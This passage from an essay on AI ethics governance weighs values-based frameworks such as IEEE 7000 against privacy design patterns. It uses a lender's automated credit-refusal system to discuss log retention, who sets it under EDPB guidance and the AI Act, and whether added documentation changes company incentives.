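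Deletion after a year also has a drawback. Someone who discovers an error in the fourteenth month would find only totals, which can't explain an individual refusal. An engineer should not choose the period alone by setting a number in a configuration file. The EDPB guidelines make the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, responsible for choosing the measures. Here the controller is the lender, even if it bought the software. Its management should set the period with advice from its data protection officer, record the reasons and tell applicants. The engineer should explain the options and make the deletion work. A regulator or court can overrule management's decision, and if the AI Act's logging duty applies, the period must be at least six months.

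### When to combine them

The lender's case supports combining the two forms. The framework sets a deadline and settles who may ask for an override, while the pattern supplies the override itself, which the lender would otherwise have to invent. Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions also support this, since participants readily raised concerns but struggled to turn them into practical measures. The trainers responded by making everyone match each concern to a requirement first, an intermediate step with much the same purpose as Hoepman's strategies.

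*Building the ethical AI framework of the future* describes a similar link, the Hourglass Model, which connects a company's policies to the design and operation of its systems so that management's rules apply at each stage of development. This is sensible because many failures, like the shortage of reviewers, involve both management and software.

A framework alone is better when nobody has solved the problem before, or when the company may need to drop the product. Patterns assume that the team will build something, and they can narrow the discussion too soon. In Prégent and Grinbaum's sessions, technical experts sometimes found one interesting technical problem and spent most of their time on it. The telemedicine start-up that tested IEEE 7000 mainly needed the support of doctors, which no software pattern could have supplied.

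Patterns alone are better when the requirement is clear and the solution is well known. A small company that has to protect stored customer data should encrypt it, and doesn't need to analyze the meaning of privacy first. Requiring a full values process for such decisions would waste time and might lead engineers to see ethics as an obstacle. A company could keep the full process for new products and for decisions that seriously affect people, and use patterns directly for the rest.

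### More paperwork, same incentives

Critics could object that a combined method adds paperwork without giving anyone a new reason to act on it. The lender's register would have six complete entries, but a third reviewer costs money every year, and the applicants who wait longest are people the lender has already rejected. Do-Ngoc and Carmel note that money, silenced staff or weak authority could plausibly explain why practice falls short of commitments in commercial companies, and none of these problems is caused by a lack of documents.

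Some evidence supports this concern. Deng and colleagues found a few studies of regulated fields, including finance, in which companies formally required fairness testing but rarely gave anyone the expertise or support to do it. Wilfley and colleagues report a warning that companies may publish an ethics statement as a substitute for real accountability. A register with more boxes could make this worse, because it looks more convincing than a statement.

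The objection is right that a method can't create an incentive, but a good record can strengthen an existing one. It lets a regulator see that the lender promised a review within ten working days, knew its capacity and ignored the alert. Otherwise, the regulator would have to discover the queue from complaints. Privacy engineering had this kind of incentive because data protection authorities can demand evidence and impose fines. Without such pressure, the lender should keep the record short and give the person who owns the requirement the power to hire a reviewer or suspend automatic refusals, because a better template won't shorten the queue if nobody has that power.
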